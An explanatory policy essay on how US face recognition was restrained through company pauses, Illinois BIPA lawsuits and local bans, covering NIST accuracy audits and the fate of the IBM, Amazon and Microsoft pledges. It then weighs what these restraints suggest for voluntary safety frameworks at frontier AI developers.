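# Lessons from facial recognition moratoria and biometric privacy lawsuits for AI self-regulation

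## How face recognition came to be restrained without a national law

Face recognition software compares images of faces to identify someone or confirm their identity. People use it to unlock phones, border officers use it to check passports, and police use it to identify people in surveillance images. An estimated 131 million Americans use it every day, and about a tenth of US police departments have it, according to *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 review by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group.

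Congress has never passed a general law covering the developers and users of face recognition. Between 2018 and 2026, restraint came mainly from voluntary pauses, biometric privacy lawsuits and local bans. In a voluntary pause, a company decides to stop selling or using a technology, and it can reverse that decision without anyone's permission. Biometric privacy lawsuits rest on state laws about data drawn from the body. The most important of these laws is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA), which requires notice and consent and gives individuals a private right of action, meaning they can sue over a violation without waiting for a public authority. Local bans are city, county or state rules that forbid named bodies, usually police and other public agencies, from obtaining or using the technology.

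The same three mechanisms might restrain frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. No general law covers them in the United States either. How well the comparison holds depends partly on which people and companies each restraint applied to, and on what the evidence against face recognition had established.

### From a photograph to a list of names

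The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists three steps in face recognition: detection, feature extraction and comparison. The software finds a face in the picture. A neural network then turns the face into a string of numbers called a faceprint (engineers say "template" or "feature vector"), and the software compares two faceprints to produce a similarity score. Developers train the network on pairs of photographs, adjusting it so that two pictures of the same person score higher and pictures of different people score lower.

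*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a report from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests these systems, describes the network as a general-purpose feature extractor, used mostly on faces of people it was not trained on. Because the network does not learn to recognize particular people, a police force can load its own mugshots and start searching without retraining it.

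Face verification compares one face with one stored face to confirm a claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks. Face identification compares one face with many stored faces, called the gallery, to find out who someone is. In both, whoever runs the system picks a threshold and treats any similarity score at or above it as a match. A false match (false positive) occurs when pictures of two different people score at or above the threshold, and a missed match (false negative) occurs when two pictures of the same person score below it. Scores for same-person and different-person pairs overlap, so a higher threshold produces fewer false matches but more missed ones. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, warns against reading the scores as probabilities, because one developer's scale runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 300 to 10,000.

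Identification also creates more chances for error. If a single comparison of two different people gives a false match with probability f, a search through a gallery of N strangers gives at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N. With f at one in 33,000, a setting NIST uses for verification tests, a search through 25,000 faces would produce a false match about half the time. With f at one in a million, it would do so about 2.5% of the time. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* cautions that the formula does not apply to products that search without making N separate comparisons.

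Police investigators can set the score threshold to zero, and the software then returns a fixed number of candidates ranked by score, whether or not the person they want is in the gallery. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) gives an example in which a search returns eight candidates with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. A reviewer using no threshold looks at all eight, while a threshold of 3.0 leaves only the first.

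### The parties in the chain

Several parties stand between the camera and the consequence, and the restraints act on different ones.

| Party | Role | Restraint that acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the network that makes faceprints | Voluntary pause |
| Vendor | Sells the software, or searches as a service | Voluntary pause; BIPA lawsuit |
| Holder of the image database | Supplies the gallery: mugshots, licence photos, pictures scraped from the web | BIPA lawsuit, if a private company |
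| User | Runs the search, sets the threshold, acts on the answer | Local ban, for public agencies mostly; BIPA lawsuit, for businesses |
| Person scanned | Supplies the face, often unknowingly | None; may hold the right to sue |

One company can fill several of these roles. Clearview AI, which sells to federal and local police, makes the software and supplies the gallery, which Clearview says holds more than 70 billion images from the internet. Customers of Amazon's Rekognition could supply their own gallery. In either case, the user keeps considerable control, because it chooses the photograph to search with and decides how much weight to give a match.

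### The evidence behind the backlash

The first influential audit tested gender classification, a technology related to face recognition. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's Gender Shades study examined three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The study used 1,270 images of government officials from Iceland, Finland, Sweden, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa, and all three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, as *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) reports. The widest gap in error rates was about 34 percentage points, according to *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021).

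Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon in a 2019 follow-up audit. According to the summary in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020), accuracy across products from Microsoft, IBM, Face++ and Amazon was again lowest for dark-skinned women. Researchers disagree about the cause. The same paper discusses work by Muthukumar, who isolated the influence of skin type and concluded that it was minimal.

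Both audits tested software that classifies the person in a single photograph as male or female, whereas face recognition compares two faceprints. Grother and colleagues fairly objected that critics were citing the audits against recognition software, which the audits had not examined. The audits gave good reason to suspect similar gaps in recognition, but researchers still had to test for them.

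The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, did test identification. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots*, it used Rekognition at the default settings to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 public mugshots, at a cost of $12.33. The software falsely matched 28 members, just over 5%. Members of color were over-represented, and six belonged to the Congressional Black Caucus, according to the ACLU's *Amazon Facial Surveillance Technology Falsely Identifies 28 Members of Congress with Mugshots* (2018), which also called for a moratorium on government use. Snow (2018), also writing for the ACLU in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, stressed that the false matches included members of both parties, both sexes and all ages.

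Amazon and the ACLU then argued over the "confidence" threshold, which the ACLU had left at the default of 80% (Suppe, 2018, *Amazon's facial recognition tool misidentified 28 members of Congress in ACLU test*). Amazon said that its documentation recommended 99% for police work, and that a gallery with a disproportionate number of people of color would produce more false matches for legislators of color. The ACLU replied that a product with inaccurate defaults and little guidance was dangerous as sold.

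Searching 25,000 faces for each of the 535 members makes about 13.4 million comparisons, so 28 false matches (counting one per member) is a rate of roughly two in a million. That would be a very good result for verification, but about one search in nineteen pointed to the wrong person. The test is therefore much better evidence of what a careless customer would have got from Rekognition in 2018 than of what a careful one would have.

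NIST published its own, much larger test in December 2019. Grother and colleagues ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from government files of mugshots, immigration applications, visa applications and border crossings. False-match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while missed-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On the good-quality application photographs, false matches were most common for West African, East African and East Asian people and least common for Eastern Europeans. On US mugshots, they were most common for American Indians. In verification, women had two to five times as many false matches as men.

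Some algorithms from China reversed the pattern for East Asian faces, which suggests the makeup of the training data explains part of the gap. But Grother and colleagues did not try to establish causes. They also used no surveillance video or pictures from the internet.

The results for identification were more mixed. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reprinted the agency's summary, which reported higher false-match rates for African American women and pointed to the risk of false accusations. This part of the test used 1.6 million FBI mugshots. However, NIST (2019) noted in its release that some identification algorithms had no detectable gap in false matches, and that those with the smallest gaps were also among the most accurate. A police force could avoid much of the problem by buying one of these algorithms, but no general federal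 law required it to.

When police investigators set the threshold to zero, the software returns about 50 candidates for every search. Grother and colleagues point out that the algorithm's gap in false matches then doesn't matter, because the result depends on how well a person picks from the list. They cite evidence that people vary widely in this skill and that some are poor at it.

The Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. Police arrested one of them, Christopher Gatlin, without corroborating evidence after a search with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. He spent 17 months in jail.

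### How accuracy has changed

Face recognition software has become much more accurate under good conditions. NIST found in 2018 that the best algorithm missed fewer than 0.2% of people in a gallery of 12 million with good portraits, but that at least 10% of images still needed human judgment. From 2020 to 2025, the error rate in NIST's mugshot identification test fell by a factor of five. The best system now misses about one correct match in 2,000 in a gallery of 1.6 million, with the threshold set so that one search in 300 gives a false match.

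Poor images make face recognition much less accurate. A leading system misses about one match in 30 when it compares an image from a kiosk camera with a gallery of visa photographs. Very low resolution also causes false matches. Grother's 2026 slides show that a face of only 32 by 24 pixels can score highly against a stranger's.

Demographic gaps have persisted even as accuracy has improved. The Federation of American Scientists calculates that among the ten best verification systems in NIST's tests, the false-match rate for West Africans is on average about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans. The chief scientist of one leading company told the federation that the gap between racial groups in practice is closer to 1.5 times. The company has an interest in a low estimate, but NIST's tests can't rule it out because they use pristine photographs. Some vendors have narrowed their gaps over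 successive versions, while others have let them grow.

Results in NIST's current identification tests vary just as much. In the examples NIST highlights, the false-match rate for other groups of women ranges from no more than three times the rate for Eastern European women to about 200 times, for East Asian women. NIST adds that such figures depend on the gallery. This one holds over three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, but that imbalance could explain only a small part of a 200-fold gap.

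### From the Illinois act to the failed federal bills

Legal restraints came before the companies' own. Illinois enacted BIPA in 2008, ten years before Gender Shades and the ACLU's test. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first US city to bar its own agencies from using face recognition, and other cities followed. In June 2020, during the protests over the police murder of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced within days of one another that they would end or suspend sales of the technology, though their terms differed.

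Democrats in Congress introduced a federal moratorium bill the same month. It failed to advance, and its sponsors tried again in June 2021 (Biometric Update, *US federal lawmakers reintroduce biometric surveillance moratorium*). The Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act would have stopped federal agencies from using the technology and withdrawn federal support from state and local police who used it (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal and Lawmakers Introduce Bicameral Legislation*, 2021). The bill also included a private right of action, which would have let individuals sue over violations (IAPP, *US lawmakers reintroduce bill on biometric surveillance moratorium*).

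The sponsors reintroduced the bill in March 2023, with Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren among those named (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use*, 2023), but it again failed to pass. A separate House bill, the Facial Recognition Act of 2025, followed in July 2025. The bill tracker LegiPlex found no companion bill for it (*Facial Recognition Act of 2025*, 2025).

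By February 2026 Jayapal, Senator Edward Markey and two other senators were proposing a narrower bill, the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which would bar only the two main immigration enforcement agencies, ICE and CBP, from acquiring and using face recognition and other biometric identification systems. It would also make them delete the data they had collected and would let individuals and state attorneys general seek civil penalties (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use*, 2026).

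Congress was still debating face recognition in May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, which saw the lack of an agreed definition of the technology as one possible obstacle. One pending housing bill would count software that infers emotion or location from a person's face, head or body. Another bill, on federal identity checks, covers only systems that identify people and verify who they are. The researchers warned that a carelessly drafted definition could cause a law aimed at surveillance to also restrict the feature that unlocks a phone.

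## Four views of what the episode teaches

With no general law on face recognition in force, people in the debate drew four different lessons from the restraints that did exist. Some say company pauses gave lawmakers time to act, while others credit the right to sue. A third group holds that only outright bans can work, and a fourth thinks all of these are poor substitutes for a general law. The groups overlap. The ACLU has sued under BIPA and campaigned for bans, and Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to police while arguing that such promises could not replace a law.

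### Company restraint buys time for lawmakers

In June 2020 Amazon barred police from using Rekognition for a year. The company explained in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* that Congress appeared ready to regulate and that the year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". Groups that search for trafficking victims and missing children could keep using the software.

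The next day, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, pledged that the company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until a national law "grounded in human rights" governed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). The pledge had no end date. Microsoft was not selling the technology to any US police departments at the time.

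The two pledges put different kinds of pressure on Congress. A fixed end date sets a deadline, but opponents of a law can simply wait until the pledge expires. An open-ended condition avoids this problem, but it lets the company judge whether a law is good enough.

Microsoft's *Facial recognition technology* (2018) had made the fullest case for this view two years earlier. It called company restraint an "inadequate substitute" for decisions by the public and its representatives. If one company refused to sell, its competitors could still supply governments. Microsoft still thought companies should move more slowly while lawmakers worked, and it had turned down some customers because of the risks to human rights.

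By December 2018 Microsoft wanted governments to start passing facial recognition laws within a year. Its *Facial recognition: It's time for action* warned of a "commercial race to the bottom" and proposed a legal minimum for everyone. Vendors would have to document their products' limits and allow independent tests. Businesses would post notices, and qualified people would review decisions with serious consequences. Police would need a court order to track a particular person in public places, except in an emergency. In the meantime, Microsoft adopted six principles of its own.

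A pause is supposed to limit harm while lawmakers work, and perhaps also to hurry them along. The Next Web raised the second possibility in the title of its 2020 article, *Microsoft’s pause on facial recognition sales could speed up federal rules*. In *Facial Recognition Moratorium Briefing #2*, Owen, Ruths and colleagues argue more cautiously that company pauses do not solve the policy problem but give Canada's government an opening to impose a national moratorium. They would keep it in place until both data protection and accuracy had improved.

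Defenders of safety frameworks reason similarly. A safety framework is a frontier developer's published policy on what safeguards or halts each dangerous capability triggers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told governments in 2023 that these policies were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it" (*Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*). He hoped governments would turn the best parts into testing and auditing rules.

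Anthropic (2026) has since explained how its Responsible Scaling Policy was meant to influence others. Rivals would copy the framework in a "race to the top". When a model crossed a dangerous threshold, Anthropic would apply the safeguards itself and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It expected to need their help because it thought some of the later safeguards would be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. The research group GovAI counts 11 other companies with similar frameworks, and its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

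If this view is right, police use of the paused products should have fallen, and other suppliers' products should not have replaced them before lawmakers acted. Lawmakers should then have passed a law, probably one that borrowed from the companies' own rules. Smith himself warned that if all the responsible companies "cede this market" to less scrupulous ones, the country would not necessarily benefit. A pause should therefore do less good the longer Congress takes.

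### The right to sue gives a rule real force

Supporters of BIPA start from the point that promises, like many laws, need someone to enforce them. BIPA requires notice and consent, forbids companies to profit from a person's faceprint, and sets rules for storing and destroying it. Texas and Washington also have biometric privacy laws, but law professor Woodrow Hartzog points out in *BIPA* that only the Illinois law gives individuals a private right of action.

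The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, considers individuals' right to sue the decisive feature of BIPA. Without it, enforcement would depend on state regulators who might have other priorities, according to ID Tech Wire's summary of the group's argument. When lawmakers proposed a national version of BIPA, EFF said the bill's most important feature was that it "empowers you (and us) to sue". The group also testified for a Maryland bill modelled on BIPA, for the same reason.

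A right to sue is of little use if plaintiffs must first prove a financial loss, since a person whose faceprint sits in a company's database may never be able to show one. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, a theme park that had taken a child's fingerprints argued that the family had to show some further harm. The Illinois Supreme Court disagreed in 2019, holding that when a company breaks the law "the injury is real and significant", as *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) recounts. EPIC had filed a brief in the case arguing that the law imposes clear responsibilities on companies. BIPA also provides for statutory damages, a sum that a company owes for each violation without proof of the size of the loss.

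The ACLU took this approach in its 2020 Illinois suit against Clearview, which described the company's business as a "nightmare scenario" of covert data collection (Bailey 2020, *Microsoft and Amazon Adopt Temporary Bans on Police Use*). Jay Edelson, a plaintiffs' lawyer in the case, argues that strong norms on biometric privacy matter even more now that AI gives companies and police more ways to track people (The Record). Plaintiffs' lawyers have an interest in the right to sue, but that isn't a reason to dismiss the civil rights groups that agree with them.

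Ferrero (2025), in the University of Chicago Law Review, goes further than the advocates need to, calling BIPA the basis of a nationwide regulatory regime and saying that businesses have changed their practices "solely to avoid BIPA liability". The view's central prediction is that companies would change products because of lawsuits, or the fear of them, and would be less willing to do so where only a public official could sue.

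Texas and Washington are natural states to compare with Illinois, but the comparison is imperfect because a company might find it simpler to change a product everywhere than to build a separate version for Illinois. In that case, identical products in all three states would be a sign of BIPA's strength.

Supporters see two threats to the mechanism. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the US Supreme Court held that a person may lack standing to sue in federal court even if a company has violated their statutory rights. EFF had argued against that result, and it also fears that a weak federal law could preempt stronger state laws.

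### Some uses should be banned outright

Hartzog also made the leading case for prohibition, with the philosopher Evan Selinger. *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* (2018) calls face recognition "the most uniquely dangerous surveillance mechanism ever invented". They accept that for many technologies the right answer is rules that reduce harm and tolerate some risk. They don't think this can work for face recognition, because its most-advertised benefits would require surveillance systems so extensive that consent rules and procedures are "no match" for the temptation to exploit those systems (Stanford CIS).

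Selinger and Hartzog (2020), in *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology*, apply the argument to police. Cameras can capture faces in bulk, from far away and without anyone's cooperation, and a person who hides their face looks suspicious. The FBI could search some 640 million photographs, compared with 145 million fingerprint records. People who fear being put on a watchlist may stay away from a protest or a place of worship, even if police never search for them.

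All of this would hold even if the software made no mistakes. Selinger and Hartzog argue that perfect accuracy might make matters worse, since officials would want to use the technology more often. They quote Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongfully arrested and held for almost 30 hours, as saying that he would not want his daughters' faces in a government database even if the software became accurate. By this argument, the improvement in NIST's test results is not reassuring.

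In *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog argues against exempting even benign uses such as phone unlocking, because they accustom people to the technology and so undermine obscurity, the protection people have when strangers can't easily find out who they are. This seems the weakest part of the case, because it rests on a forecast about public attitudes, and face verification on a phone does not itself identify anyone in a crowd. Stark (2019) leaves slightly more room for exceptions, comparing face recognition to plutonium and calling for a ban "for almost all practical purposes".

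Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, wants Congress to ban all surveillance uses of facial recognition. Campaigners who favor a ban also distrust technology companies' requests for regulation. A BuzzFeed News op-ed that Kalbag quotes, *Don't Regulate Facial Recognition. Ban It.*, accuses the companies of asking Congress for laws and then helping to write them, so that nobody debates whether to allow the technology at all.

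The strategy is to begin where voters have the most influence, since a city council can stop its own police from using facial recognition without persuading a vendor or Congress. By August 2020, Selinger and Hartzog could list 13 cities in California, Massachusetts and Maine that had banned government use of the technology, and three states that had stopped police from using it with body cameras. In an earlier op-ed, they called even limited prohibitions "an important start" and took the first city bans as proof that the public was ready. They saw the federal moratorium bill as a way to spread such bans.

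To protect these local gains, the ACLU led a coalition against a California bill that would have set rules for face recognition and, Bailey reports, undercut the bans in San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley. Matt Cagle, an ACLU lawyer, urged Microsoft to drop its support for state bills that would "legitimize and expand" police use, according to Vanian (2020), in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*. The ACLU's demand of Amazon was less absolute than Selinger and Hartzog's position. It wanted a moratorium "until the dangers can be fully addressed" (Axios, *Amazon to halt police use of its facial recognition technology*, 2020), so police might one day use the technology again.

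People who hold this view should expect a ban to stop the agencies it names from using facial recognition, whichever company supplies them, and should expect states and eventually Congress to follow cities in passing bans. They should expect little where governments rely on company pauses. In 2020, Selinger and Hartzog thought Clearview would pick up the business that other companies gave up.

### Piecemeal restraints are a poor substitute for a general law

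Civil liberties critics and business groups share this view for different reasons. The critics think piecemeal restraints are too weak, while the business groups think lawsuits and local rules punish useful technology.

Jake Laperruque of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, put the critics' case in June 2020. POGO's *What Comes After Big Tech’s Halt in Facial Recognition Sales?* set four tests for the pauses:

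- The companies should name the police agencies that had already bought their software.
- They should stop sales to federal agencies as well as local police.
- They should submit to independent testing before resuming sales, which Amazon had so far refused to do with NIST.
- They should say how long the pauses would last, and whether they would extend them if Congress had not finished.

Even moratoria that met every test would not have satisfied Laperruque, because there were dozens of other vendors, many of which sold only to law enforcement. If all of them stopped, an agency could still build its own system or use the FBI's. Critics therefore predict displacement, in which a use that is restricted in one place continues elsewhere or through another supplier or agency. Laperruque wanted Congress to halt all government use of facial recognition while it worked out strict limits.

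Fight for the Future more bluntly called the pauses "essentially a public relations stunt". It expected the companies to spend the year making their software more accurate, and Bailey quotes it as seeing this as a further danger. The broader charge is "ethics-washing", which Green (2021) defines in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* as talking about ethics to deflect critics and fend off regulation, without committing to act differently. If Green's account fits the pauses, they should have weakened the pressure for a law, which is the opposite of what Amazon said it hoped for.

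The Wilson Center's *Why Banning Facial Recognition is Not Enough* makes the same complaint about bans. A moratorium on one technology doesn't cover other software that may treat people unfairly, such as the tools that produce risk scores for parole decisions. The center wanted a national AI strategy with an ethical framework and technical standards.

Business groups object most to the right to sue. The US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform (ILR) argues that BIPA rewards lawyers for finding technical violations that hurt nobody. ILR's *A Bad Match* (2021) counts 15 class actions from 2008 to 2016 and more than 900 cases by September 2021. Many of the cases concerned time clocks that scanned employees' fingerprints. One defendant was a family-run chemicals company with 65 employees. ILR would leave enforcement to state attorneys general, cap damages and give companies time to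 correct violations before anyone could sue.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, adds that differences between state laws make compliance harder. It wants narrow, nationally consistent laws aimed at high-risk practices, according to Biometric Update's *US computer, comms group has problems with states’ biometric privacy bills*.

The two groups agree more about the patchwork than about what should replace it. Laperruque wanted strong federal limits on government, and he warned against any bill that vendors supported and privacy experts did not. ILR advised state legislatures and wanted fewer people to be able to enforce the rules on companies. This disagreement may help explain why the patchwork has lasted. Biometric Update's *Could the right to sue remake US biometrics privacy lawsuits?* identified the private right of action as apparently the biggest obstacle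 to new state biometric laws.

ILR also argues that BIPA has "inevitably deterred" businesses from adopting biometric technology, a claim the law's supporters would welcome. If so, lawsuits did change what companies deployed, and the two sides disagree about whether the lost uses were worth having.

### The argument from analogy to frontier AI

The argument that frontier developers can be restrained in the same ways depends on five premises, and the published comparisons support some of them better than others.

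1. *The two technologies pose similar problems for regulators.* MultiState's *How Facial Recognition Regulation Previews AI Policy Battles*, written as Google launched its Gemini model in 2023, compares face recognition with large language models. In both cases developers scraped public data from the internet, researchers worried about bias, and the government turned to NIST for testing. These parallels are real, but they mostly concern privacy and fairness. The gravest risks that safety frameworks address, such as help with biological weapons, have no counterpart in face recognition. Amodei looks elsewhere for his comparison. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likened frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and said that later systems might be more like nuclear materials.

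2. *Lawmakers are slow enough in both cases for interim restraints to matter.* Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that discussions of AI safety had yet to gain real traction at the federal level. Amodei makes the same point about speed, warning that AI could change beyond recognition in the years Congress can take to act. This premise looks secure, although it also means that an interim restraint may have to last a long time.

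3. *The same mechanisms are available.* Safety frameworks stand in for company pauses, private lawsuits for BIPA cases, and state limits for local bans. MultiState expected a private right of action to be a "particularly powerful lever" in AI law as well. The match between frameworks and pauses is loose, however. Amazon stopped police use at once, whereas a framework typically promises action only if a model reaches a certain level of capability. Either can change without anyone's permission. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls itself voluntary and a "living document".

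4. *The mechanisms restrained face recognition.* Here the four views contradict one another, and an announcement by a company or a vote by a city council does not settle the matter. What counts is whether fewer people had their faces scanned or searched, or whether those who did had better protection.

5. *Whatever made the mechanisms work also holds for frontier AI.* This is the most demanding premise. City bans act on police departments that answer to local voters, while a frontier developer can serve the whole country from elsewhere. A BIPA plaintiff can point to a faceprint that a company took without consent, but nobody can sue over a catastrophe that has not yet happened in the same way. In one respect frontier AI looks easier, because only a few companies train the most capable models, compared with dozens of face recognition vendors. A pause by even one of them would cover more of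 the market.

Competition may cancel that advantage. An Anthropic insider who takes "significant responsibility" for the company's 2026 revision writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That provision reflects the same worry Smith had about ceding the market. Critics see the revision as proof that companies abandon voluntary limits that become expensive. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some now consider such commitments worthless. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, had taken the original pledge to mean that a company unable to control its models "would stop building them" (AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*).

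The evidence of danger differs too. NIST could measure false matches and publish the results. Anthropic says its models have approached its capability thresholds without clearly crossing them, which left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. A company that pauses to give lawmakers time has to convince them that there is a problem that needs legislation.

The analogy can also support pessimism about AI self-regulation. If company pauses failed even when the harm was measurable and there were mass protests, they may do worse when the harm is only predicted. But if they failed because there were so many face recognition vendors, we can infer much less about an industry with a few leading companies.

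### Where the views part

The argument made by Amazon's and Microsoft's defenders holds only if police use of face recognition fell at least temporarily after the pauses, rather than moving to other suppliers. Laperruque, Selinger and Hartzog all expected other vendors to supply the police instead.

People disagree about whether the lawsuits changed products or only cost companies money. Ferrero is confident that they changed business practices. Clearview's lawyer, Floyd Abrams, said that the settlement of the ACLU's case required no "material change" in the company's business model, which the ACLU had sued to change. Settlement amounts can't resolve the disagreement, because a company can pay and carry on as before.

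Another question is whether the bans survived rising crime, lobbying and requests from police, and whether officers obeyed them or asked a neighboring force to run the search. Selinger and Hartzog's strategy depends on bans lasting long enough to spread.

It is still unclear whether the conditions for success hold for frontier developers. A company must keep its voluntary limit even when a rival goes ahead, a lawsuit needs a plaintiff with an injury that courts recognize, and a state needs leverage over companies that can operate elsewhere.

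## Did company pauses reduce police use of face recognition?

There is no good evidence that the pauses reduced police use of face recognition overall. IBM and Microsoft had little or no police business to give up, Amazon's pause was narrower than the company had announced, and other vendors were already supplying the police. A less famous pause by Axon, the leading US maker of police body cameras, probably did the most to hold back a police use of the technology.

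### What the companies promised

On June 8, 2020, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress in a letter that the company was leaving the general-purpose face recognition business (Axios, *IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, 2020). He also called for a national debate on whether and how police should use the technology (quoted in ASIS International, *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*). Amazon followed on June 10 and Microsoft on June 11.

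| | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording in June 2020 | "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" | "a one-year moratorium on police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology" | "will not sell facial-recognition technology to police departments in the United States" |
| Customers covered | All buyers of general-purpose products | Police; since late June 2020, only police departments comparing faces in criminal investigations | US police departments |
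| Customers left out | Apparently, buyers of custom-built systems | Groups that look for trafficking victims and missing children; possibly federal investigators | Police abroad; apparently, US federal agencies |
| End condition | None | One year at first; none since May 2021 | A national law grounded in human rights |
| Sales given up | Few, if any | Unknown, but some police customers | None to US police departments |
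| Present status | In force by IBM's account, despite a 2023 UK contract | In force in May 2026, in the narrower form | In force in July 2025 |

IBM gave up little by leaving the face recognition business, according to NBC News' *Big Tech juggles ethical pledges on facial recognition with corporate interests*. The company had taken its video analytics product, which included face recognition, off the market in May 2019 and relaunched it a year later without face recognition. John Honovich, founder of the surveillance testing site IPVM, called IBM a small player for which leaving was not a hard business decision.

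Microsoft had no US police departments as customers when it made its pledge, though it had pitched its software to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) in 2017 and 2018. Amazon did have police customers, including the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which had used Rekognition since late 2017 to compare mugshots with surveillance video. NBC News could not establish how many other law enforcement customers Amazon had.

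Google had made a similar choice in December 2018, when it announced that its cloud division would not offer a general-purpose face recognition service until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. It had no such product to withdraw, so it gave up only possible future sales.

Axon's decision in June 2019 was harder, because police wanted face recognition on their body cameras. The company's independent AI ethics board spent a year on this question. It concluded that the technology was not yet reliable enough to justify this use, and was particularly worried about unequal performance across races and genders. The board asked Axon not to develop face-matching products, and Axon agreed, according to Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. Axon's own statement, as quoted by EFF, was looser. The company said that it would not be "commercializing face matching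 products on our body cameras at this time".

### What became of the promises

In June 2023 IBM signed a contract with the UK Home Office, the ministry for policing and immigration, to build a platform for matching fingerprints and faces. The project has five stages, according to the award notice (Home Office, 2023). The third moves immigration records onto the platform and installs a face-matching algorithm, and the fifth adds face matching for law enforcement. The notice valued the contract at £65.7 million, a figure later corrected to £54.7 million (Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear*).

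IBM denies that it broke its promise. According to Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, a spokesman said the platform helps police and immigration officers identify suspects from a database, cannot take in video and is not used for mass surveillance. But the platform is designed for face identification, the type of facial recognition that IBM itself said in September 2020 was "most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling" and other abuses.

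IBM's defence depends on the term "general purpose", which arguably doesn't cover a system built for one government. However, Biometric Update notes that IBM's policy paper uses the term without defining it, so outsiders cannot tell which contracts would break the promise.

Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021 without explanation, but it had already narrowed the pause by then. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of the company's service terms and found no mention of the pause on June 24, 2020, two weeks after the announcement. The terms included the pause from June 26, but only for criminal investigations. Amazon used the same narrow wording when it described the pause to shareholders in 2022.

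The difference mattered in January 2024, when FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported on an FBI project called Project Tyr. In its public list of AI uses, the Justice Department described the project as in an "initiation" phase. The FBI was customizing Rekognition to find "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information" in images and videos. The entry did not mention face recognition, and neither Amazon nor the department would tell FedScoop whether the FBI had access to it. Amazon said the pause covered police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations, and denied relaxing it.

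Rekognition can label a gun or a car without analyzing faces, and customers need separate permissions for object labeling and face analysis, so Project Tyr is weak evidence that Amazon broke its promise. Amazon's contract terms are better evidence of how little the promise covers.

In the May 2026 terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, the pause still applies to "police departments" investigating crimes, with an exception for finding missing persons. But a separate clause sets conditions for "Law Enforcement Agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations:

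- A trained person must examine the evidence independently before anyone acts on an identification that could affect a person's civil liberties.
- The agency must publish a description of how it uses face recognition.
- Sustained surveillance of a particular person requires independent review, such as a warrant, except in an emergency.

AWS defines these agencies as government bodies whose main purpose is criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution. The FBI seems to fit this definition, and AWS links to an FBI statement as an example of public disclosure. The conditions therefore seem to allow federal investigators to use the feature. Amazon may have written them to apply after the pause ends, but when Computer Weekly asked whether the pause covered the FBI, the company's reply did not settle the question.

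Microsoft has added restrictions since 2020. In 2022 it began requiring new customers to apply for access to face recognition (*Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*). Its terms as of July 2025 prohibited use of its Azure face service "by or for U.S. police departments", which also rules out use by contractors working for the police.

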